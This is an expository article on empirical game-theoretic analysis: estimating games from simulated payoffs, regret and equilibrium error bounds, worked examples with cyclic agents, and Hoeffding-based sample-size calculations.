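# Empirical game theory: estimating games from sampled payoffs

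## Games that can only be sampled

Empirical game theory, more often called empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA), studies strategic situations whose payoffs nobody can write down in advance. The analyst runs a simulator, or has the competing programs play real matches, and builds a game from the participants' average payoffs. Researchers have studied auctions, financial markets, poker and Go this way. Every payoff in such a game is estimated from a finite sample, so the usual questions of game theory (what rational players would do, which strategy is strongest) become partly questions of statistics.

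### The payoff table

A game in normal form consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of strategies and a payoff function. The players choose their strategies simultaneously. A strategy profile specifies one strategy for each player, and each player's payoff function assigns a number to every profile. A two-player game can be written as a table. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games* (Kiekintveld, 2008) uses the following game. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the row player's payoff is listed first.

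| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 7, 4 | 10, 10 | 4, 2 |
| **U** | 6, 2 | 11, 4 | 5, 5 |

A player who chooses a single row or column plays a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and its support is the set of pure strategies to which it assigns positive probability. When players use mixed strategies, their payoffs are expected values. If the row player plays U and D with equal probability, the column player's expected payoff is (2 + 4)/2 = 3 from L, 7 from M and 3.5 from R. M is then the column player's best response, the strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy.

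Write u_i(σ) for player i's expected payoff at a profile σ, and σ_−i for the strategies of everybody except i. Player i's regret is the most that i could gain by changing only their own strategy:

r_i(σ) = max over s in S_i of u_i(s, σ_−i) − u_i(σ)

The maximum only needs to cover the pure strategies S_i, because a mixture earns an average of what its pure strategies earn and so cannot beat the best of them. The regret of the profile, r(σ), is the largest regret of any player. A profile whose regret is at most r is an r-Nash equilibrium (most of the literature uses ε instead of r), and a profile with zero regret is a Nash equilibrium. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium, though it may be mixed.

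Kiekintveld's table has exactly one Nash equilibrium, (U, R). M gives the column player a higher payoff than L in both rows, so the column player never uses L. In the remaining columns, U gives the row player a higher payoff than D, and the column player's best response to U is R. Each player earns 5 at (U, R). Each would earn 10 at (D, M), but the row player could get 11 by switching to U, so that profile has regret 1. The equilibrium has zero regret even though both players earn less there, because regret measures only the most a player could gain by deviating alone.

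The argument depends on comparisons such as 11 against 10. Suppose someone had measured the 11 as 9.8. Then (D, M) would also pass the equilibrium test, and the analyst could not tell from the table that it should have failed.

### Two kinds of query

RoboCup, a competition in which teams of robots play football, is one of Kiekintveld's examples of a well-defined game without a payoff table. The rules fix the legal moves and the objective, but nobody can say what the score between two given teams will be without playing the match, which takes time and money. An analyst can make payoff queries, in which they run a chosen strategy profile once and observe each player's payoff. Theorists work with two models of what a query returns.

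In the exact-query model, each query names a pure strategy profile and returns every player's true payoff there. In *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries*, Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues (2013) assume that the algorithm initially knows only the number of players n and the number k of pure strategies each player has. Repeating a query gives no new information, and kⁿ queries reveal the whole game, so the problem is to find an equilibrium with far fewer. The model suits games with many payoffs that are each easy to compute. One example is Colonel Blotto, which Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) analysed in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*. Two players each distribute 100 troops over five battlefields, the larger force takes each field, and whoever takes more fields wins. Each player has about 4.6 million ways to place the troops, but the payoffs for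 any pair of placements are quick to compute and contain no noise.

The noisy-query model covers everything with chance in it. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, write the payoff as u(s; x), where s is the profile and x is a random condition: the cards, the buyers' tastes, the seed of the random number generator. Each run draws a fresh x from a distribution 𝒟 and returns u(s; x). The true payoff is the expectation

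u(s) = E[u(s; x)], with x drawn from 𝒟.

When a game can only be sampled, repeating a query is useful because the average payoff over m runs converges to u(s) as m grows. No finite number of runs gives u(s) with certainty, so any guarantee allows some probability of failure, δ. The number of runs needed depends on the accuracy wanted and on how widely the payoffs can vary. The analyst must also divide a limited budget between trying new profiles and running old ones again. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues assume that queries take far more computation than anything else, including solving the game afterwards.

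In 2008, Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman called these two settings the revealed-payoff model and the noisy-payoff model. The revealed-payoff model, in which payoffs are observed exactly, is a simplification in most applications, but it is useful because it separates the difficulty of choosing profiles from the difficulty of averaging out noise.

### What lies between the situation and the estimate

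*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey by Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), applies the whole procedure to a small auction. Three players bid for three goods, sold one after another by sealed bid, and the highest bidder for each good pays what they bid. Each player's valuation of the goods is random. A full strategy would specify a bid for every valuation and every history of earlier sales, which is far too much to enumerate, so the survey restricts the players to a simple rule. Before each sale, a player calculates how much the next good would add to the value of the goods already won, assuming no further wins, and bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of that amount.

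Wellman and colleagues simulated each distinct profile 10,000 times. When all three players bid the fraction 0.3, each earned 51.5 on average. If only one player switched, that player earned 44.2 by bidding 0.5 and 28.9 by bidding 0.7. So everyone bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium of the estimated game, and it is the only one.

How much does that tell anyone about bidding in a real auction? Error can enter in four places.

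The simulator is itself a model. Somebody chose the distribution of valuations and the auction rules, and if those are wrong, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The simulator differs very little from the real game when the strategies are programs, such as Go programs, and each run is an actual match between them.

The analyst has also excluded almost all strategies. In the auction, the lowest permitted fraction, 0.3, won. A lower fraction such as 0.2 might have done better, but the table has no entry for it. Wellman and colleagues tried adding 0.4. A lone player who switched to it earned about 50.5, one point less than by staying at 0.3, so the equilibrium remained.

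The auction has three rounds, and players learn things as they play, whereas a normal-form game has one simultaneous choice. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) describes each simulated play as a path through a game tree. The usual estimate keeps only the payoffs at the end of the path, and the paper investigates whether keeping some of the tree gives more accurate payoff estimates from the same number of runs.

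Last comes sampling noise. An average of 10,000 draws is still an average of draws.

The true game is the table of exact expected payoffs for the chosen strategies, the values to which the averages would converge if the simulator ran forever. The analyst never sees this table and works instead with the empirical game, a table of estimates. Statistical guarantees concern the distance between the two tables, so they address sampling noise but not the other three errors. Usage varies. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure* applies "true game" to the whole large game of interest, including strategies that no one has simulated, which a bound on sampling error does not cover.

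In Kiekintveld's list of steps, the analyst chooses candidate strategies, simulates them to estimate payoffs, and solves the estimated game. If the solution looks doubtful, the analyst adds simulation runs or candidate strategies and solves the game again. In practice, the analyst repeats this cycle several times.

### How fast the table grows

If n players each have |S| strategies, there are |S|ⁿ profiles. The auction has 3³ = 27. But its players are interchangeable, because nothing distinguishes them before chance assigns the valuations. It makes no difference who bids 0.5 when the other two bid 0.3, so the analyst only needs to record how many players use each strategy.

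Each profile corresponds to a row of n identical marks, one per player, with |S| − 1 dividers separating the users of each strategy from the users of the next. The row has n + |S| − 1 positions, and choosing which n of them hold marks gives C(n + |S| − 1, n) profiles. For three players and three strategies, that is C(5, 3) = 10 profiles instead of 27. One run can also contribute to several payoff estimates. For example, a run of the auction profile in which one player uses each fraction yields a payoff for 0.3 (32.0 on average), 0.5 (37.6) and 0.7 (27.0).

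| Players | Strategies each | All profiles | Interchangeable players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 243 | 21 |
| 20 | 3 | 3,486,784,401 | 231 |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 2,002 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 92,378 |

Symmetry greatly reduces the number of profiles to sample when a game has many players and few strategies. It helps much less when both numbers grow, and at 10,000 runs per profile, the last row of the table would take over 900 million runs. Many games are only partly symmetric, with players who are interchangeable only within a role. A game with three buyers and three sellers, each with three strategies, has 10 × 10 = 100 profiles, compared with 729 without symmetry. Where even the reduced table is too large, analysts leave parts of it empty or fit a model that predicts the missing payoffs.

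### History

Wellman and colleagues trace the idea of a game over a deliberately restricted set of strategies to Armantier and co-authors in 2000. The earliest published example they found of estimating such a game's payoffs by simulation is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation. Walsh studied supply chains in which agents bid in a combinatorial auction that determines whether a chain forms and who belongs to it. He simulated combinations of bidding strategies from one parametric family and looked for approximate equilibria among them. He then joined a group at IBM that was modelling automated markets, and their joint 2002 paper analysed pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies. It introduced the heuristic payoff table, which has one row for each way of dividing the players among the strategies. With twenty agents and three strategies, the table has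 231 rows, while a full matrix would have about 3.5 billion cells. At the University of Michigan, Michael Wellman and a succession of doctoral students developed the approach into a research programme. Much of their work used the Trading Agent Competition, a series of market games for which research groups submitted trading programs. One of their analyses helped to explain why the 2003 supply-chain tournament repeatedly fell into ruinous price cutting. Wellman's short overview *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2006) gave the programme its name.

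A second line of work came from evolutionary game theory, which studies how each strategy's share of a population changes with its payoffs. Researchers at Maastricht applied it to poker and double auctions, and some of them later took it to DeepMind, where the strategies were learned agents. *α-Rank* (2019), for example, treats versions of the Go program AlphaGo as strategies and their win rates against one another as payoffs, and calls the resulting table a meta-game. In 2017 DeepMind researchers also published policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a procedure that trains a new agent as an approximate best response to a mixture of the existing ones, adds it to the table and repeats. By 2026 the strategies were often language models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) played six models against each other in every possible match-up across four social dilemmas, then simulated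 how a population choosing among them would evolve. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) uses 13 models as strategies and about 80,000 simulated games, and each cell of its table holds the average result for one pair of models. Researchers also still apply the approach to markets, where it began. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) estimates its table by simulating each pair of strategies repeatedly from different starting states.

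### Three agents in a cycle

Papers in this field often cite a cycle among three Go programs. Tuyls and colleagues studied two weakened versions of AlphaGo, one using only its value network and one using only its policy network, and Zen, an older commercial program. The value-network version beat the policy-network version, which beat Zen, which beat the value-network version. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the win rates as 0.7, 1.0 and 0.6.

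A made-up trio of agents, A, B and C, with smaller margins is better for comparing methods, because small margins make sampling hard. A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time and C beats A 52% of the time. There are no draws, and an agent wins 50% of the time against a copy of itself. Two players each choose an agent, and a player's payoff is the probability that their agent wins. The table gives the payoff of the player who chose the row.

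| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| **B** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| **C** | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The game has nine profiles, or six when the players are treated as interchangeable. Three of those six match an agent against itself, and the analyst already knows their payoffs. One player's win is the other's loss, so each of the remaining three profiles has only one unknown number. Three exact queries would determine all three numbers. A noisy query is a single match that returns 1 or 0.

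No pure profile is an equilibrium, since C is the best response to A, B to C, and A to B, but some profiles come close. If both players field A, either could gain 0.02 by switching to C. This potential gain, called regret, is 0.05 when both field C and 0.10 when both field B.

To find the equilibrium, suppose that both players mix, with weights a, b and c on the three agents. If all three weights are positive, the agents must all earn the same against the mixture, because otherwise a player would drop the weakest. That common payoff must be 0.5, which is what a mixture earns against itself when the two players are in identical positions. Subtracting 0.5 from every entry of the table leaves three conditions:

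- for A, 0.10b − 0.02c = 0
- for B, −0.10a + 0.05c = 0
- for C, 0.02a − 0.05b = 0

The first gives c = 5b and the third gives a = 2.5b; the second then holds automatically. The weights sum to one, so 8.5b = 1, and

a = 5/17 ≈ 0.294, b = 2/17 ≈ 0.118, c = 10/17 ≈ 0.588.

This is the only equilibrium. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium strategy must earn exactly 0.5 against each of the three agents, because the mixture just found uses all of them. The equations that express this requirement have only one solution.

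Each agent's equilibrium weight is proportional to the winning margin in the match between the other two. C gets the most weight because A beats B by the largest margin, even though C's average score across its row is only 0.49, against about 0.527 for A. For the Go programs, the same rule gives a weight of 0.625 to the value-network version, 0.125 to the policy-network version and 0.25 to Zen. Weighting A, B and C equally would be a poor substitute for the equilibrium, with a regret of about 0.027, which is higher than if both players always fielded A.

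The cycle depends on C's narrow edge over A. Suppose the analyst plays 100 matches between the two. C wins 52 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so A comes out ahead in roughly 31% of such samples. If A also leads B in the sample, as it almost certainly will after 100 matches, the empirical game has no cycle, and its only equilibrium is for both players to field A every time.

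## How payoff errors become errors in the equilibrium

Suppose C wins 48% of its sampled matches against A, although its true win rate is 52%. The analyst then works with this table.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| **B** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| **C** | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The estimated game no longer has the cycle, and in its only equilibrium both players field A. These strategies are far from the true equilibrium, in which players field A less than 30% of the time. The analyst's answer is still nearly right in terms of payoffs, because the true regret of A against A is only 0.02.

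Most theorems about the accuracy of empirical games bound the true regret, which is the most a player could gain in the true game by deviating from the estimated equilibrium. They don't bound how far the estimated strategies are from the true ones.

### Twice the largest error

Write û_i for player i's estimated payoffs and ε for the largest error anywhere in the table:

ε = max over players i and pure profiles s of |û_i(s) − u_i(s)|

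An empirical game is a uniform approximation with error ε if every pure profile's payoffs are within ε of their true values. The same bound holds for mixed profiles, because a mixed profile's payoff is a weighted average of pure payoffs, with the same weights in the empirical and true games. Its error is therefore a weighted average of the pure-payoff errors, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

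Tuyls and colleagues proved that an exact equilibrium of the empirical game is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the true game. Let σ̂ be the empirical equilibrium. For any player i and any alternative strategy s,

u_i(s, σ̂_−i) ≤ û_i(s, σ̂_−i) + ε ≤ û_i(σ̂) + ε ≤ u_i(σ̂) + 2ε.

The first step replaces a true payoff with its estimate, and the last step replaces an estimate with the true payoff. Each replacement changes the payoff by at most ε. The middle step holds because σ̂ is an equilibrium of the empirical game, so no player gains by switching to s there. Therefore no player can gain more than 2ε by switching in the true game. If the solver stopped early and returned a profile with regret γ in the empirical game, the middle step adds at most γ, and the bound becomes 2ε + γ.

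The factor of 2 is necessary in general. If a player has two strategies truly worth 0.46 and 0.54, errors of 0.04 in opposite directions make both look worth 0.50. An analyst who then picks the worse one has a regret of 0.08, twice the error in each payoff.

When both players choose agent A, only one of the two errors is possible, because the analyst already knows that an agent wins half its matches against a copy of itself. The regret is therefore at most ε = 0.04. The true regret is 0.02, and would be the same if the analyst had estimated C's win rate against A at 30%, since true regret depends only on the chosen profile and the true payoffs. The bound describes the worst game consistent with errors of a given size, and the regret is smaller in most games.

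The proof doesn't depend on the source of the errors. It would also apply to a biased simulator or to payoffs predicted by a model, if those errors could be bounded. Sampling noise can be bounded, and the number of samples required grows as 1/ε².

### Finding every equilibrium

The 2ε bound is enough for an analyst who needs one good profile. Someone predicting how a market will behave may need to know all the equilibria of the true game, and then it matters whether the empirical game lacks some of them or has extra ones.

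Wellman and colleagues call an equilibrium of the empirical game spurious if it is not an equilibrium of the true game. They borrow two measures from information retrieval. Recall is the fraction of the true game's equilibria that the empirical game also has. Precision is the fraction of the empirical game's equilibria that are not spurious.

In the flipped example, both are zero. They would be zero for almost any sample from this game, even a very large one, because a tiny error in one winning margin shifts the equilibrium weights, and a slightly different mixture does not count as the same equilibrium.

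The remedy is to look for approximate equilibria in the empirical game. Write E_r for the set of profiles with regret at most r, so that E_0 is the set of exact equilibria. For a uniform approximation with error ε, Areyan Viqueria and colleagues proved that

E_0(true game) ⊆ E_2ε(empirical game) ⊆ E_4ε(true game).

Both containments follow from the argument above. The argument also holds with the two games exchanged, so an exact equilibrium of the true game has regret at most 2ε in the empirical game, which proves the first containment. For the second, setting γ = 2ε shows that a profile with regret at most 2ε in the empirical game has true regret at most 4ε.

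An analyst who lists every profile with an estimated regret of at most 2ε therefore misses no true equilibrium. The list will usually contain other profiles, but none with a true regret above 4ε. Vorobeychik had shown in 2010 that the equilibria of the true and estimated games agree in the limit of infinitely many samples, whereas the containment theorem holds at any finite accuracy.

The flipped example shows how much or how little this can matter in practice. The table gives the regret of each pure profile and of the true equilibrium in both games.

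| Profile | Regret in the true game | Regret in the empirical game |
|---|---|---|
| Both play the true equilibrium mixture | 0 | 0.024 |
| A against A | 0.02 | 0 |
| C against C | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A against C | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| B against B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A against B | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| B against C | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With ε = 0.04, the analyst lists every profile whose estimated regret is at most 0.08. The list includes the true equilibrium, as the theorem guarantees, but also three of the six pure profiles and many mixtures. The second containment limits the true regret of every profile on the list to 0.16, which rules nothing out because no profile in this game has a regret above 0.15. To be certain of excluding the profile in which both players field B, the analyst would need 4ε < 0.10, which means estimating every win rate to within 2.5 percentage points.

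Wellman and colleagues tested how sample size affects the number of spurious equilibria in 100 randomly generated auction games, each with three bidders, four goods and three bidding strategies. Each bidder's valuations came from a different distribution, so the bidders were not interchangeable and each game had 27 separate pure profiles. They estimated every game from 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 samples per profile and recorded which profiles passed as approximate equilibria. At 100 samples, many that passed were spurious, and the number of spurious equilibria fell steadily as the samples increased.

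In that experiment, taking more samples made the estimated payoffs more accurate. It also made the test stricter, because the experimenters set the permitted regret from a confidence bound that shrinks as the sample size grows. The "true" equilibria were themselves estimated from 10,000 samples per profile.

Lowering the regret threshold removes spurious equilibria gradually in some games and all at once in others. In *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022) used the random game generator GAMUT to draw 100 games of each of eight types, with 300 to 350 pure profiles per game. They then counted the pure profiles whose regret fell below various thresholds. In random zero-sum games, lowering the threshold removed spurious equilibria a few at a time. In each Grab the Dollar or Dispersion game, all the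 spurious equilibria appeared at a single threshold, and there were none below it.

If such a cutoff is large, a rough estimate of the payoffs is enough to identify every pure equilibrium exactly. If it is tiny, even the spurious equilibria have almost no regret, so few samples are also enough for an analyst who only wants low regret. Careful sampling helps most when the cutoff is between these extremes.

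### Where the answer jumps

An arbitrarily small change in one estimated win rate can move two thirds of the equilibrium weight in the three-agent game from one agent to another. Suppose C's estimated win rate against A rises from 45% while the other two matches stay at their true values. As long as it is below 50%, the only equilibrium is for both players to field A. At exactly 50%, every mixture of A and C that gives A at least a third of the weight is an equilibrium strategy. Just above 50%, the cycle returns and the weights are again proportional to the margins, with about one third on A, two thirds on C and almost nothing on B.

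The regret of fielding A, by contrast, changes continuously. It is zero until C reaches 50%, then grows by one percentage point for every point C gains.

Keeping the error in every estimated win rate below 0.02 would prevent this mistake, because each agent would still appear to beat the one it really beats. But with errors just under 0.02, the estimated equilibrium could still give A any weight between about 0.16 and 0.47, although the true regret of that equilibrium could not exceed 0.04. Some methods of ranking agents are sensitive to payoff errors in the same way.

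A profile with very low regret can give a badly wrong forecast of what the players will earn. Changing the row player's payoff at (U, M) in Kiekintveld's table from 11 to 10.01 reduces the regret of (D, M), where both players earn 10, to 0.01. The only exact equilibrium is still (U, R), where both earn 5. An analyst who measured the 10.01 as 9.99 would accept (D, M) as an equilibrium. The 2ε bound would hold, but the forecast payoffs would be twice what the players earn at the exact equilibrium.

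This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, where a player's payoff at any profile with regret r is within r of the equilibrium payoff.

### Other properties of the game

Regret is one of many properties an analyst might compute from estimated payoffs. Cousins and colleagues give a general condition under which the computed values are close to the true ones. A property has Lipschitz constant λ if changing every payoff by at most ε changes the property by at most λε at every profile. If λ is finite, a uniform approximation of the game gives a uniform approximation of the property.

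Three rules are enough to find the constant in many cases. Taking a weighted average with weights that sum to one never enlarges the largest error. Neither does taking a maximum or a minimum. Adding or subtracting two quantities adds their constants.

Regret is the largest value of one payoff minus another, so its constant is 1 + 1 = 2, and payoff errors of at most ε change regret by at most 2ε. In the table of regrets above, no entry differs between the two games by more than 0.04, half of what this bound allows. An empirical equilibrium has an estimated regret of zero, so its true regret is at most 2ε, which proves the 2ε theorem.

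A strategy's worst-case payoff is a minimum over what the opponents might do, so its constant is 1. The same holds for a player's maximin value, which is the highest worst-case payoff among the player's strategies. In the flipped example, A's worst-case payoff rises from 0.48 to 0.50, a change of 0.02, which is within the permitted 0.04.

Gini welfare measures how well the players do as a group. It sorts the players from lowest to highest payoff and takes a weighted average of their payoffs, with weights that never increase along the way. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the player with the lowest payoff gives the egalitarian measure. Payoff errors can change the order of the players, but they change Gini welfare by at most the largest error in any player's payoff, so its constant is 1. This holds because the lowest payoffs get the largest weights, which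 makes Gini welfare the minimum of the weighted averages over all ways of assigning the weights to players, and none of those averages can change by more than the largest payoff error.

The estimate of a property's highest value is accurate to within λε, but the profile with the highest estimate may have a true value up to 2λε below the maximum, because the estimate may be λε too high for that profile and λε too low for the best one. For regret, this rule would give a loss of up to 4ε, but the loss is at most 2ε because the minimum regret is known in advance to be zero.

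These constants translate a tolerance r into a required accuracy for the payoffs.

| What the analyst wants | Payoff error allowed |
|---|---|
| A player's maximin value, to within r | r |
| The Gini welfare of a profile, to within r | r |
| A profile whose Gini welfare is within r of the best | r/2 |
| One profile with true regret at most r | r/2 |
| A list with every equilibrium and nothing of regret above r | r/4 |

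Some reasonable measures have no finite constant. Power-mean welfare raises each player's payoff to a power ρ, takes a weighted average and then takes the ρ-th root. At ρ = 1 it is the ordinary weighted average, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest payoff. The constant is 1 for ρ ≥ 1. For negative ρ it is finite but grows without limit as ρ approaches zero. For 0 ≤ ρ < 1, no finite constant exists.

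At ρ = 0 the measure becomes the geometric mean, or Nash welfare. Consider two players with payoffs of 0 and 1, whose geometric mean is 0. If the analyst overestimates the first payoff by 0.01, the geometric mean becomes 0.1, ten times the error. An overestimate of 0.0001 gives 0.01, a hundred times the error. Cousins and colleagues tested this by drawing 100 random games within 0.02 of a three-player congestion game, in which a player's payoff is lower when others use the same facilities. The welfare error stayed within 0.02 for ρ above 1 and was fairly small for ρ below −1, but it could become very large for ρ between −1 and 1.

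Estimates of Nash welfare still converge as the payoffs become more accurate, though perhaps slowly when a player's payoff is near zero. The price of anarchy is harder to estimate because it compares the best welfare the players could achieve with their welfare at equilibrium, and equilibria can appear or vanish when a payoff crosses a threshold. In Kiekintveld's original table, lowering the 11 to just under 10 makes (D, M) an equilibrium, and the highest total payoff at any equilibrium jumps from 10 to 20. Cousins and colleagues conclude that no estimator of such a discontinuous property can be guaranteed to converge.

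### Weighting errors by how often they matter

The quantity ε depends only on the worst estimate in the table, so it is a poor summary when an analyst has measured some payoffs carefully and deliberately neglected others. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) faced this problem in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, where they simulated a few payoffs in contests between network attackers and defenders and used a model to predict the rest. For two-player games, they derived a bound that weights each error in a player's payoffs by the probability that the opponent's equilibrium strategy plays the corresponding action.

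Let (p̂, q̂) be an equilibrium of the empirical game, where the row player uses the mixture p̂ and the column player uses q̂. Write Δ(i, j) for the estimated minus the true payoff of the row player at row i and column j. Against the mixture q̂, the error in the payoff from row i is

e_i = Σ_j q̂_j Δ(i, j),

and the error in the row player's equilibrium payoff is ē = Σ_i p̂_i e_i. A column that the opponent never plays has q̂_j = 0 and drops out, however wrong its entries are.

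The true gain from switching to row i equals the estimated gain, minus e_i, plus ē. The estimated gain is at most zero, because p̂ is a best response in the empirical game. Taking the row where the remainder is largest gives the first and sharpest bound:

regret ≤ max_i (−e_i) + ē.

This can increase only if the analyst underestimates the payoff of an alternative or overestimates the payoff of the equilibrium itself.

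Three looser bounds follow, each from the one before. Let w_i = Σ_j q̂_j |Δ(i, j)| be the same weighted error with all the signs removed. Then

max_i (−e_i) + ē ≤ max_i w_i + Σ_i p̂_i w_i ≤ 2 max_i w_i ≤ 2ε.

The first step holds because removing signs can only increase a sum. The second holds because an average of the w_i cannot exceed the largest of them, and the third because each w_i is an average of errors that are all at most ε. The last expression is the standard bound again. The same chain holds for the column player with the roles exchanged. Any regret left by the solver is added at the end.

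In the flipped example the opponent always plays A, so only the first column matters. The only error in that column is in C's payoff, which the analyst has estimated 0.04 too low, so max_i (−e_i) is 0.04. The equilibrium payoff of 0.50 is exact, so ē is zero and the first bound is 0.04, half the standard bound of 0.08.

Two variations show the difference. In the first, the analyst also thinks B beats C 75% of the time instead of 55%. In the second, the analyst has the correct win rate for C against A but thinks A beats B 64% of the time instead of 60%. The cycle remains in this second case, and the estimated equilibrium has weights of 5/21 on A, 2/21 on B and 14/21 on C.

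| | C–A wrong by 0.04 | C–A wrong by 0.04 and B–C by 0.20 | A–B wrong by 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Signed bound, max(−e_i) + ē | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Unsigned bound, max w_i + Σ p̂_i w_i | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.011 |
| Twice the largest weighted error | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.019 |
| Standard bound, 2ε | 0.080 | 0.400 | 0.080 |

The extra error in the middle column makes the standard bound five times as large. It leaves the others unchanged because neither player plays B or C in the empirical equilibrium. The error in the last column is the same size as the one in the first but has half the effect. It matters mainly to a player who switches to B, because the analyst has underestimated B's payoff against A, and the opponent plays A less than a quarter of the time.

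The signed bound is exact in the last column and twice the true regret in the first. The bound and the true regret differ by the estimated gain that the derivation dropped. In the first column, the estimated gain from switching to C is −0.02, which offsets half of the error. When the equilibrium uses all three agents, their estimated payoffs are equal, so the dropped term is zero.

Lanier and colleagues compared the bounds on three games with 21 strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. One was a small version of Colonel Blotto. The other two shared a payoff table that the experimenters built from hidden strategy qualities, but differed in the information available to the prediction model. For each game, the experimenters used five simulation budgets, ranging from 5% to 70% of the payoff entries, and ran 16 random seeds at each budget, for 240 runs in all.

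On average, the signed bound was 25% of the standard bound, the unsigned two-term bound was 33%, and twice the largest weighted error was 47%. In the median run, the signed bound was 2.3 times the true regret, and the standard bound was 11.4 times. These figures include the regret left over by the solver. Without it, the signed bound fell below the true regret in three of the Blotto runs.

The conditions favoured the new bounds because the sampling method concentrated on payoffs that seemed likely to affect the equilibrium, so its largest errors tended to fall where the weights were zero. If an analyst sampled every payoff equally, the errors would be more even and the improvement would probably be smaller.

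A more serious limitation is that every bound in the chain contains the difference between the estimated and true payoffs, which an analyst doesn't know in practice. Lanier and colleagues could compute the bounds because they had the true payoff tables for their test games. In their conclusion, they describe the four-to-six-fold improvement as available without the true payoffs, but in their experiments they found it only for bounds that use those payoffs.

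An analyst can compute a version of the guarantee that assumes the highest possible payoff for every deviation nobody has simulated and adds a margin for noise. With four simulator runs per entry, this guarantee averaged about 0.94 on the two games with hidden qualities and 0.52 on Blotto, while the average true regrets were between 0.017 and 0.062. It held in all 48 runs, but a guarantee of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1 rules out almost nothing. The margin for noise alone was 0.48, and only more simulator runs per entry can reduce it.

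The weighted bounds also apply only to the equilibrium that the solver returned. In the flipped example, they show that fielding A is a reasonable choice, but not that the true equilibrium mixes all three agents. An analyst who wants every equilibrium still needs a uniform approximation.

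## How many samples each payoff needs

The guarantees so far depend on ε, the largest error in the payoff table. With enough samples, an analyst can keep ε small with high probability. To calculate how many samples are enough, the analyst first bounds the error in one estimated payoff and then accounts for the number of payoffs in the table.

### One payoff

Suppose the analyst averages m independent samples of one payoff, and every sample lies in a range of width c. For a match scored 1 or 0, c = 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average û is far from the true payoff u:

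P(|û − u| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²/c²)

The proof treats the two directions of error separately. For any positive number λ, the average is too high by at least ε exactly when exp(λm(û − u)) is at least exp(λmε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given positive level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. The mean of exp(λm(û − u)) is a product of m factors, one per sample, because the samples are independent. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(λ²c²/8) for any variable with range c. The probability that the average is too high by at least ε is therefore at most exp(mλ²c²/8 − λmε). This bound is smallest when λ is 4ε/c², where it equals exp(−2mε²/c²). The same bound holds for averages that are too low, and adding the two gives the factor of 2.

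Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives an interval. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|û − u| ≤ c √(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

After 738 matches, an agent's observed win rate is within 0.05 of its true win rate with probability at least 95%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many matches.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the samples. A variable with range c has a variance of at most c²/4, which it reaches only if it takes the two extreme values with equal probability. The inequality in effect treats every payoff as if it had this maximum variance.

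### The whole table

An interval that fails 5% of the time is not good enough for a table with hundreds of entries, because some of the intervals will probably fail. The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the table has K unknown payoffs and each interval fails with probability at most δ/K, then the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. Replacing δ with δ/K in Hoeffding's interval and solving for m gives the number of samples that each payoff needs:

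m ≥ c² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

Tuyls and colleagues were the first to apply Hoeffding's inequality to empirical games in this way. K counts only the numbers the analyst has to estimate. In the three-agent game, K = 3, one for each pairing. With c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 120 ≈ 4.79.

| Payoff error ε | Guaranteed regret 2ε | Matches per pairing | Matches in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 958 | 2,874 |
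| 0.025 | 0.05 | 3,830 | 11,490 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 5,985 | 17,955 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 23,938 | 71,814 |

The first row takes nearly 3,000 matches and guarantees almost nothing, because a limit of 0.10 on the true regret rules out none of the profiles in which both players field the same agent. With the 3,830 matches per pairing in the second row, the analyst can be confident of excluding the profile in which both players field B from a list of all approximate equilibria. The analyst needs about 6,000 matches per pairing to be confident that each agent will appear to beat the one it really beats. Even the last row guarantees only what two players could achieve by always fielding A.

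The number of samples each payoff needs depends much less on the number of payoffs, K, than on the accuracy, ε, because K appears inside a logarithm. At ε = 0.05, a table with 1,000 unknown payoffs needs 2,120 samples of each, and one with a million needs 3,501. The total number of samples still grows slightly faster than the table, since every profile needs its own samples and the number per payoff also rises.

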